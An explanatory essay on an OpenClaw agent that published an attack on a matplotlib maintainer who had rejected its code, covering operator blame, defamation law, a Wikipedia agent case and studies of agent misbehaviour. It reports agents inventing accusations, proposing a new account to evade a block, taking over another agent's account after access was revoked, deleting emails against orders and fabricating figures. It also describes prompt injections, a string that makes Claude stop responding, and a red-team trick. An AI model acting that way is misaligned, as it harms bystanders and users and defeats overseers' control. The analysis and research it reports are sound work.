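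It is less certain when the operator understood what had happened. The agent's reports of "negative feedback" may have sounded like a quarrel about code, and a person giving five-word replies might not have looked further. But Shambaugh published his account on 12 February and asked the operator to contact him, and news outlets soon covered the story. Ignorance could explain a day or two of the delay, but probably not all six days.

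Shambaugh suspected that the operator was too interested in watching the experiment to stop it, but fear of an angry crowd is at least as plausible a motive. Fear is a poor excuse, though, because the operator could have stopped the agent and deleted the page attacking Shambaugh without revealing who they were.

A better argument for leaving the post up is that the public needed a record. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account for that reason. The operator could have kept the text and put a correction above it. Instead, according to a notice on the agent's GitHub profile, activity would stop on 17 February, and deleting the agent's virtual machine would make its internal structure unrecoverable. If the operator went through with this, they kept the accusations against Shambaugh and destroyed the records that could have supported their denial.

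### The agent's case for its operator

Before the operator came forward, the agent's account argued that the operator deserved less blame, in a comment on its website's repository that Shambaugh copied onto The Shamblog. The first argument was that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The second was that a boss who says "don't do that again" after the event "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand".

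The second point makes more sense as a claim about knowledge, since most people would otherwise think better of the boss who gave the warning. A boss who urged restraint beforehand must have expected trouble and cannot claim surprise, while one who spoke up only afterward may have had no reason to expect it. This argument has some merit, because people are less to blame for harm they could not have foreseen, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this one outside a laboratory.

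Failing to expect a harm excuses someone only if they had no duty to think about it. Otherwise an operator could avoid blame by never considering what the agent might do. This operator had told an agent to write about its dealings with people on GitHub and to publish without review. Even if they could not predict this attack in detail, they should have expected that the agent might eventually publish something unfair about one of those people.

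The operator had considered what a misbehaving agent could do to them, and protected their personal data by running it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts. They took no comparable precaution for the people the agent would interact with.

The first point fails because an operator has far more control over an agent than an employer has over an employee. The operator can rewrite its personality, take away its blog, make it wait for approval or switch it off. Another defense in the comment is that the agent can "only operate within the parameters" it received. If that is true, the person who set those parameters is responsible.

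### The "social experiment"

The operator wrote that they had "kind of framed this internally as a kind of social experiment". Keeping that framing internal weakens the defense, because the maintainers did not know they were taking part in an experiment. The agent's website disclosed that it was an OpenClaw agent, which counts in the operator's favor, but maintainers do not agree to be experimental subjects just by knowing that a contributor is software.

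The operator admitted in the statement that the agent might waste maintainers' time, but suggested it could be worth it. At worst, they wrote, maintainers could "close the PR and block the account". That is a fair point about bad code, since a project that takes contributions from strangers expects some useless ones. But Shambaugh did close the pull request, and the agent responded by attacking him.

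Open-source developers had already been through one bitter argument about unannounced experiments. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota were studying how securely the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, reviewed code. They sent the developers deliberately flawed patches, which they called "hypocrite commits". Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, quoted a timeline by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which recorded that the patches came "under false identities". One of the email addresses used the name "jameslouisebond". Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reported five patches from two fake accounts.

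The scandal broke in April 2021, when the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman took newer patches from the university to be a continuation of the experiment. He banned the whole university and wrote, "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on", according to Tom's Hardware. Das wrote on the Linux site It's FOSS that the researchers had breached trust by neither consulting the maintainers nor asking permission.

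MJ Rathbun's operator compares well with the researchers in one respect. The researchers hid who they were and sent bad code on purpose, while the agent disclosed that it was an AI and its pull request was a real attempt at an improvement. In most other respects the operator compares badly. The researchers had a defined question and sent a handful of patches. The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, but did not know when important lines in the agent's instructions had changed and described no condition for ending the experiment, though harm to a bystander is an obvious one. The agent also attacked a person's character, which the hypocrite commits did not do.

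The aftermath was also very different. The Linux Foundation and its board asked the researchers to disclose every flawed patch and withdraw their paper. The researchers apologized, but Kroah-Hartman would not accept the apology until they took the steps the Foundation had set out, according to Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* (2021). In May, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) contained another apology, for the extra work and for an "inappropriately designed" project. The board also proposed that the university review its patches internally before sending them and that researchers help write a guide to good practice, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

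The ban was unfair to many people because it covered an entire university for the actions of a few researchers, and the advisory board soon said that the recent patches seemed to be in good faith after all. But it gave the kernel developers leverage, because the university was identifiable and wanted to be allowed back. Matplotlib's maintainers, by contrast, were dealing with an anonymous person who could have started again under a new account.

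The operator's apology began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh had by then published three posts about the attack and its effects on him, so the operator had little reason to write "if". Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted.

### Developers, model providers and onlookers

OpenClaw's developers bear some responsibility for making a careless setup so easy. They supplied the scheduler, the personality file that the agent could edit, and apparently the prompt that made MJ Rathbun's version of it more aggressive. Nenad N, a reader of The Shamblog, complained that the agent's "entire safety layer lived inside that document and nowhere else". The model's training also provided some protection, and he was promoting his own agent software, but his complaint about OpenClaw is fair. The default file urged caution, but the developers could foresee that some users would be reckless,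 even though they knew nothing about this operator.

The affair does not seem to have hurt the software's creator. Five days after the attack, Geerling (2026) complained in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that OpenAI had just hired the creator to help bring agents to everyone.

The company whose model wrote the post could perhaps have trained it to refuse. But a critical blog post about a rejected contribution is not obviously harmful, so the model would have had to detect that this one was unfair. Because the operator rotated between model providers, only the operator could have monitored all of the agent's activity.

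Onlookers cannot share the blame for the attack post, because they began provoking the agent only after it was published. Kim Bruning described the refusal-triggering text and the prompt injections in a comment on The Shamblog, and wrote, "Frankly it's the humans who are scaring me most here." If an onlooker had made the agent attack somebody else, both the onlooker and the operator would have been to blame, the operator for leaving the agent running in public while strangers tried to hijack it.

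### Does anyone answer for it?

Many people think the operator is clearly responsible. Shambaugh told the agent in the GitHub thread that responsibility for its conduct "rests on whoever deployed it", and GitHub applies the same principle in its rule on automated accounts. Chibana, in *You Can't Outsource Accountability to a Bot*, wants communities to agree that deploying an agent carries the same social obligations as acting in person. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, observes that people often give an agent a goal and leave the method to it, but argues that a human still "created the conditions that made that action possible".

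Others fear that the blame ends up with nobody. madewithlove's *Bots and Boundaries* says that the agent acts in public and the operator in private, and that the damage is "attributable to nobody". An essay from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) suggests that society may sometimes want to hold agents themselves responsible once they have adapted to their surroundings in ways nobody can fully predict. An agent that can rewrite its own personality file is close to what the essay describes.

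In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, argues against treating agents as persons because it would invite "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by pointing at the machine. An agent can simulate regret, he writes, but it cannot bear a punishment or repair the damage. MJ Rathbun, for example, published a fluent apology and within days proposed using a different account to get around another project's refusal.

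The operator may be to blame even though nobody could find them when madewithlove's article appeared. A person's blame also doesn't shrink because others share it. OpenClaw's developers could have built safer software, but that doesn't make the operator any less careless for telling the agent not to ask.

The simple view is right that the operator is responsible, but that doesn't settle how badly they behaved. BCS, a commenter on Schneier's post, compared agents to cars and guns, whose users are always responsible but should be judged more or less severely depending on their intent and negligence. The operator acted with malice if they ordered the attack; otherwise, they were negligent beforehand and then knowingly left the harm in place for most of a week.

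Schiavi also borrows from medicine the idea of "moral residue", which applies in either case. It is the sense of responsibility that remains even after a justified decision, when no option could have met every obligation. An operator who chose carelessly certainly owes something to the people affected, since even a doctor who chose well can still owe something.

It is hard to decide whether the operator should have given their name. They wrote that identifying themselves would not bring much value, and they had good reason to fear what strangers might do. But they could have apologized to Shambaugh privately under their own name while staying anonymous to the public. He had invited them to get in touch, and as far as anyone has reported, they contacted him only anonymously.

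## Could the operator be held liable in law?

Shambaugh could try to sue the operator for defamation, but he would have trouble winning. Nobody has publicly reported a lawsuit, prosecution or regulatory action over the attack post. In a text that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh described the post as defamatory and called for policy on operators' liability. Many US states allow one year for a defamation claim, and under that limit he would have until around 11 February 2027 to sue.

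It isn't clear which law would apply, because the operator has not said what state or country they live in. Each US state has its own defamation rules, but the Supreme Court has set limits under the First Amendment that apply in all of them.

### Fact or opinion?

A defamation claim requires more than an unfair attack. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a case about a chatbot's false statements, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) listed five elements. The statement must be defamatory, the defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the plaintiff, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and there must be an injury. The plaintiff must also show some degree of fault and, in a case like this one, prove that the statement was false.

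The attack post named Shambaugh and strangers read it, so two elements of defamation, publication and reference to him, are easy to show. A false statement of fact is harder to find. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a writer can't escape liability just by putting "in my opinion" in front of an accusation, but the accusation has to state or imply something that evidence could prove false.

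The post's opening, which Sumsub (2026) quotes, says Shambaugh "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". That is a factual claim about why he closed the pull request, but it is close enough to the truth that he could not win a defamation case over it. Courts ignore small inaccuracies if the gist is right.

The agent's claim about Shambaugh, "It's insecurity, plain and simple," could be false, but no evidence could settle what he felt. The agent also introduced the passage as what it thought had happened and gave the facts behind its guess. Courts usually treat such a guess as opinion, because readers can look at the same facts and disagree.

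The agent also wrote that the maintainer "hid comments from other bots on the issue". GitHub's records could prove that true or false, so it is a statement of fact. However, few people would think less of a maintainer for hiding bots' comments, so the claim would hardly damage his reputation even if it were false.

The hypocrisy charge is a better basis for a claim, because the agent compared two speedups and left out that Shambaugh had measured both. Many states allow a claim when a writer arranges true facts to give a false impression. Some also require evidence that the writer intended or endorsed that impression, which would be hard to show for an operator who never read the post.

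Shambaugh's best legal claim is probably over the "hallucinated details" he complained about. If the agent invented a specific event or quotation that made him look dishonest in his work, he would have a much stronger case than he would over its remarks about prejudice or insecurity. He would have to point to the exact words, which he has not publicly done.

### How careless must the operator have been?

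The answer depends on whether Shambaugh counts as a public figure. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care over the truth.

If the operator really did not read the post, a public figure suing over it would almost certainly lose. A person can't know that an accusation is false without knowing what it says, and failing to check is not enough for recklessness, because the Supreme Court requires serious doubts about the truth.

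A software maintainer who isn't widely famous could still be a limited-purpose public figure, which courts define as someone who has taken a prominent part in a particular controversy. The operator could argue that Shambaugh qualifies because open-source developers were already debating AI contributions and he helped to enforce a well-known project's policy. I don't think that would be enough, because closing one pull request with a short comment is very different from trying to sway a public debate. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* notes that targeted defamation like this used to be a worry mainly for public figures.

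The attention the maintainer received after the attack should not weaken a defamation claim by making him a public figure. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued a US senator who had publicly ridiculed his research. The Supreme Court held that the resulting attention did not make the scientist a public figure, because defendants can't create their own defense by making the person suing them well known.

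Negligence would probably be the standard. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence must generally show actual harm if the subject is of public concern, but the harm need not be financial. Adams let the Delaware case proceed partly because the plaintiff had described specific fears for himself and his family, which was enough at that early stage. Shambaugh has described lost time and worry but no lost job or income, so any award might be small.

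### A publisher who did not read the post

Defamation law developed around people who wrote the words or could read them before publication. This operator could have read what the agent wrote before it was published, but chose not to.

That doesn't necessarily protect them from liability. In defamation law, a person can publish something carelessly as well as deliberately, for example by leaving a damaging letter where others are likely to read it. Someone who sets up a blog, gives a program the login and tells it to make frequent posts has done much more to cause publication than someone who leaves a letter out.

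The operator's better argument is that a reasonable person would not have expected such an attack. A court might accept this argument if it asked whether anyone could have predicted a long denunciation of a matplotlib maintainer. It would be less likely to do so if it asked whether a language model that writes about named people without anyone checking its output might eventually write something false about one of them. Language models were notorious for making false statements well before February 2026.

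Lawyers disagree about how well negligence suits such cases. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an agent will harm somebody. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Hawthorne's problem is real for an operator who has taken every sensible precaution, but this operator did not take the obvious precaution of reading posts about people before they were published.

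Good faith alone may not protect the operator before a jury either. The Free Speech Center's *Jury says New York Times defamed Alabama basketball player* describes a 2026 verdict against the newspaper over an incorrect story about a fatal shooting. The newspaper called the story "an honest mistake".

### Other routes to liability

The most direct approach is to treat the agent as a tool, which makes the operator the publisher of whatever it posts. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, supports this. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. This approach works very well if the operator ordered the post. If they did not, they would still be the publisher, but Shambaugh would have to prove that they were at fault.

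The operator might try to rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites and their users from liability for content that someone else provided. The law probably protects GitHub, which only hosted the post. It is less likely to protect the operator, because the operator's own software produced the post and no other person wrote it. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content, but courts have not settled the question. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) reports that legal experts think developers, platforms and users could all face liability, depending on how far humans were involved.

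Shambaugh probably could not bring a claim for negligent supervision, even though nobody was watching the agent. California's general rule, as a California Legislature analysis summarizes it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. But US courts rarely let a plaintiff recover for damage to reputation through a negligence claim, because that would let people avoid the constitutional limits on defamation claims. He could still use the poor supervision as evidence of fault in a defamation case.

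The operator also left the post up for days after learning of the backlash. In most states, a web page counts as published only once, on the day it appears, so leaving it up does not create a new claim. An exception covers people who knowingly leave someone else's defamatory words on property they control. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court applied it to a tavern whose bartender was slow to remove a message about a woman from the men's room wall. The agent's blog is quite similar, and this claim would not depend on who wrote the post. But courts may not extend the rule to websites, and Shambaugh would still have to show that the post contained a defamatory statement.

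Employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule would be ideal for Shambaugh, but it covers only agents in the legal sense, who must be persons, and software is not one. Lawmakers could change that for some systems. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan that Delaware officials announced in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. A hobbyist's coding agent is not a firm, though, and a victim would gain little from suing a legal person with no money.

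Product liability is the weakest of these routes and would do little to hold the operator responsible, because it is mainly used to sue the makers of a defective product, such as OpenClaw's developers or a model provider. It also usually covers physical injury and property damage rather than harm to reputation, and OpenClaw's developers give their software away.

### California's AB 316

The Shamblog quotes the operator as writing, "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to publish the takedown. In California, the operator could not use that as a defense by itself. AB 316 had taken effect about six weeks before the agent published its attack. The law's text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section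 1714.46* covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, which plainly includes the OpenClaw agent that the operator used.

The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a lawyers' commentary in Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". That seems more accurate, because defendants may still present other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

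So under AB 316 the operator could not argue "the agent did it, not me", but could argue "I had no reason to expect the agent to do it". The same facts support both arguments, so a judge would have to distinguish the permitted one from the barred one. Shambaugh would still have to prove that the post contained a false statement or that the operator was negligent, and the operator could still deny being negligent. AB 316 matters only if a court applies California law.

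### How "Acting with AI" divides the fault

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a Stanford University paper, contains the most detailed legal analysis of the case so far. It uses the attack on Shambaugh as "Case D", one of four examples. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that when people act together, their plans fit together and each person adjusts to the other. An agent can imitate this well enough that its user stops checking, so Yao proposes that courts look for the point at which the agent departed from the plan its user had authorized.

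Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step. In collaborative planning, a person might set the goal and let the agent choose how to reach it. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with one nobody gave it. A court would use the agent's log to classify the harmful step. It would check whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals and actions connected that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action without asking for confirmation.

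In Case D, the operator first authorizes the agent to find bugs, respond on GitHub and blog, all of which is lawful. Yao classes this as collaborative planning. When the agent turns the rejection into a personal attack, the case moves toward drift. When the agent publishes without review, Yao returns to collaborative planning and asks why the system allowed such a consequential step without confirmation.

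The operator's share of the fault then depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. But Yao writes that a "developer or deployer may still bear primary liability" if the system let an agent publish harmful claims without review or fine-grained permissions. A user who deliberately chooses an autonomous mode is more at fault, but the design is still defective if the agent treats a general permission to reply as permission to invent accusations. The operator's instruction, "you respond, dont ask me", closely resembles the general permission in that example.

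I have two doubts about applying this to MJ Rathbun. The operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub, and the attack post was a vicious account of one of them. Ordinary steps connect the instruction to the post, so by Yao's own test, writing it looks more like a bad way of doing an assigned job than like drift. For that situation, Yao draws on the law of independent contractors, under which a client who sets only the goal is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. But a victim can sue a human contractor and can't sue an AI agent. Applying the same rule to a hands-off operator would also reward the operator for not supervising the agent.

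Yao moves liability from the user to the developer or deployer so that the victim still has someone to sue. That makes sense when a company runs the agent as a service and a customer types a request. Here the operator installed free software on their own machine, wrote or accepted its personality file and gave it a blog, so the operator was the deployer as well as the user. Much of the liability that Yao removes from the operator as user therefore falls on the operator as deployer.

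Yao's treatment of missing records is more useful. If the party who controlled the logs cannot produce them, Yao would let a court assume that they contained something unfavorable to that party. Courts sometimes do this already when a party destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. If the operator did delete the agent's virtual machine, the deletion could seriously hurt their defense, particularly since Shambaugh had publicly asked for its records. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases.

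### What courts have decided about AI falsehoods

Courts have so far dealt mostly with companies whose chatbots or search tools gave false answers. The first major US decision was *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement. The journalist had seen repeated warnings about errors and worked out that the story was false. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains why Walters's claim failed. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown even negligence, and that he had no damages to recover.

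MJ Rathbun's operator could not rely on much of that reasoning. The agent published to everyone on the web, and some readers took its side. Its website disclosed that it was an AI, but that disclosure does not warn readers that an accusation may be false.

In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over 22 statements, including invented accusations that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. Starbuck says that Google's AI produced output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google reasonably objected that he could not claim the AI routinely produces falsehoods and then rely on that output. Adams let the allegation stand because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, and left the question of the output's reliability for later.

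Starbuck had written to Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared, and Adams accepted that ignored warnings could support a finding of actual malice. That may matter for operators who keep an agent running after complaints, but it helps Shambaugh less because he complained after the only post that attacked him. The operator would have been in a far worse position if the agent had then written a second attack.

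Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory at all, because Google had assumed for its motion that it could. It is also still unsettled what effect disclaimers have and whose knowledge counts when a company's AI makes a false statement. In another case against Google, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric says customers canceled contracts after an AI tool falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River is seeking over $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

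In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the court rejected the argument that users know to check such answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google has challenged the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). The court's reasoning would not apply directly to a private person with no business, but the idea that people are responsible for what their system publishes could.

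None of these rulings concerns an individual whose agent published an accusation nobody had asked for. Congress may act before a court decides such a case. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that members of Congress were drafting bills, that experts doubted whether existing law covers rogue agents, and that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe.

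### The position in the European Union

The EU's AI Act would not help Shambaugh much either. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties it places on deployers. A hobbyist's experiment may well qualify, although this one involved regular public dealings with other people's projects. Even if the exemption did not apply, the Act does not give victims a general right to damages.

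The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that an AI's operator or developer had caused their harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, not harm to reputation. It excludes free, open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, ten months after the attack.

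A victim in Europe would therefore rely mainly on national defamation law, as in the German case. Data protection law might also help, because its exemption for household activities does not usually cover publishing another person's details on the open web.

### Finding an anonymous defendant

Shambaugh would have to identify the operator before he could get a judgment against them. He wrote on The Shamblog that he had found a few clues but would not share them because he did not want a witch hunt.

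In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena companies that may know who the person is. The first subpoena would go to GitHub, which could supply the account's email address and the IP addresses and times of its logins. GitHub would normally notify the account holder first, so they could object anonymously. A second subpoena would go to the internet provider or hosting company responsible for those IP addresses, to find out which customer was using them. The subpoenas might not identify the operator if they had used a throwaway email address and a service that hides their IP address.

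A model provider might have better information, because people usually pay for access with a card. Shambaugh would first have to work out which company to ask. If the company still had logs to search, he could then request the customer details for an account that had generated distinctive sentences from the attack post around the time it appeared. Federal privacy law lets many online services give a civil litigant customer records but not the contents of private messages. If that law covers model providers, he might get a name but would have to obtain the prompts from the operator. An order to a foreign provider would be slower and might achieve nothing.

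Anonymous speakers also have First Amendment rights, so many courts require some evidence for the claim before they let a plaintiff unmask one. Courts sometimes rule against the speaker, as when Wharton (2025) denied an anonymous defendant's requests for dismissal and a protective order in *Masterworks, LLC v. John Doe*. But Delaware's leading case, *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), is a bad sign for Shambaugh. A town councilman wanted to identify a blogger who had called him paranoid and written of his "mental deterioration". The state's Supreme Court required him to try to notify the blogger and to produce enough evidence for each part of his claim that he could be expected to prove at that stage. It then dismissed the case because no reasonable reader would have taken the posts as statements of fact. If a judge read "It's insecurity, plain and simple" the same way, Shambaugh could lose his case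 before he learned the operator's name.

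## Do other unsupervised agents treat people this way?

Agents often misbehave, but very few are known to have turned on a person who refused them something. Only one other documented case looks much like the attack on Shambaugh. It happened a month later on Wikipedia, and the agent's operator may have been involved.

### An agent that Wikipedia blocked

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognized the style of a language model and flagged the problem on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent replied that it was built with Claude and ran on OpenClaw. It added a notice to its user page disclosing that an AI operated the account, but Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. One editor posted a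 string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, which strangers had also tried on MJ Rathbun. The agent went quiet, and another editor blocked it.

A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked it there what it had been for. The agent answered at length and volunteered its operator's name. When another editor posted the string again, it had no effect, and the agent wrote a complaint accusing that editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker" (an insulting word for a robot) and of harassment for trying to shut it down. The block kept the agent from filing the complaint formally, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider doing so. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

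The agent moved to a blog on GitHub, as MJ Rathbun had. In a post titled "The Interrogation", it called the block "fair" but portrayed the editors as hostile and left out its own complaint. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent as writing, "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reported that the agent also warned other agents on Moltbook about the string.

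In both cases, a volunteer project refused an OpenClaw agent, which then complained publicly about the people responsible. But TomWikiAssist accepted the decision itself, and it was right about one of its main complaints, that somebody had tried to disable it. It also raised the complaint first on a page where other editors could judge it. Neither The Wikipedian nor Gizmodo describes it looking into an editor's past or inventing a motive for one, the worst features of the attack on Shambaugh.

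It is also doubtful that TomWikiAssist acted alone. Its operator told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, and Gizmodo concluded that the agent had been performing at its owner's behest. That is a reasonable reading of the blog post, but the complaint came before the post, and the operator's remark does not clearly apply to it. Still, he seems to have been following events. The editor the agent accused found evidence in its code history that the operator had changed the code between the two uses of the string.

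A reader of The Shamblog guessed that MJ Rathbun's operator had asked the agent to protest, and that it wrote a character attack instead. Something similar may have happened here, with a milder result.

The published accounts do not connect TomWikiAssist to MJ Rathbun, though it could have been imitating that agent, whose story was by then a month old and widely reported. Later in March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been ignoring warnings. According to The Wikipedian, that account simply shut down.

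### Incidents that people posted on X

The largest collection of agents' misbehavior is in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization. The paper covers real cases of "scheming", defined as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share, and "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

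The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them as irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, mainly on how strong the evidence was that scheming-related behavior had occurred. A score of 5 required clear evidence and a worrying explanation that was more plausible than the mundane one. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

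Most of these only just qualified. The model gave 516 of them a 5, 152 a 6 and 29 a 7. Only MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh scored 8, and no incident scored 9.

That score does not make it the most harmful incident in the collection, since other agents deleted databases and years of somebody's photographs. MJ Rathbun's case scored well partly because the evidence was so good. The agent had published both the attack and a log of how it prepared it. Because of that openness, the attack does not fit the researchers' own definition of scheming, which requires concealment. They classify it as "strategic misalignment", meaning that an agent takes several steps toward a goal that the user or developer did not intend. They also write that the agent acted outside its deployer's intentions, but that claim depends largely on the operator's word.

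Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Claude scored 0.77 against the consensus of two human experts, who scored 0.70 against each other. That is a good result, but the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each kind of behavior, whereas fewer than one post in 200 qualified in the real data. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 200, it would produce about 900 false positives, as many as all the qualifying posts. A test on 52 posts is too small to rule out that error rate. The instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt should have reduced such errors, and the researchers read the highest-scoring incidents themselves.

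Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. The researchers say the reasons may include more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in what people report. Publicity may have contributed too, because the last month began on 9 February, two days before the attack on Shambaugh.

The same team has continued counting under the name Loss of Control Observatory. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. But the earlier study had found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the count must have fallen a lot by June before rising again, so the July figure is weak evidence of steady growth. Eastern Eye (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 incidents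 for the year up to its report.

### Whom the agents on X harmed

Most of the examples that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe involve agents harming or deceiving their own users. An OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another agent invented view counts for supposedly viral posts, promised to stop when its user caught it, and then kept inventing them.

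Several agents in the collection met an obstacle, as MJ Rathbun did. After its operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, one agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. A second found an unblocked way to delete files after its usual way failed. A third could only make plans, so it started another agent that had permission to carry them out. These agents got around the restriction without attacking the person who had imposed it. MJ Rathbun did much the same when it proposed reopening its blocked PySCF request from a different account. Attacking the person in the way looks unusual even among agents that misbehave after a refusal.

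However, the method is badly suited to finding attacks on strangers. It depends on transcripts and screenshots, which usually come from the agent's user. Users have good reason to complain publicly when an agent deletes their files, but they may prefer to keep quiet when it insults a stranger. The stranger could post about the insult but would not have the transcript, and the scoring rules give a claim without supporting evidence a 2 at most.

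Shaffer Shane and colleagues list other biases. X has many software professionals and AI enthusiasts, employees often cannot share their transcripts, and people are more likely to post about dramatic incidents. Eastern Eye confirms that software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases. The researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. That is probably right, although some of those they counted may be ordinary mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a misunderstanding from the pursuit of a different goal.

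### Researchers who tried to make agents fail

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead set out to cause failures. They ran OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them email accounts, lasting memory, Discord access and unrestricted shell access. Four of the agents they name ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to trick or break them.

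The study includes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which an attempt did not go as planned. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They reasoned that, as in security testing, one clear example is enough to show that a weakness exists.

The eleventh case is the closest to the attack on Shambaugh. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and told it that a man named "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about him on Moltbook. Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list and to others outside it. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, study participants were asking about the urgent message.

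The supposed attacker did not exist. His name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. Ash passed on a serious accusation without checking it, which could have harmed anyone with the same name.

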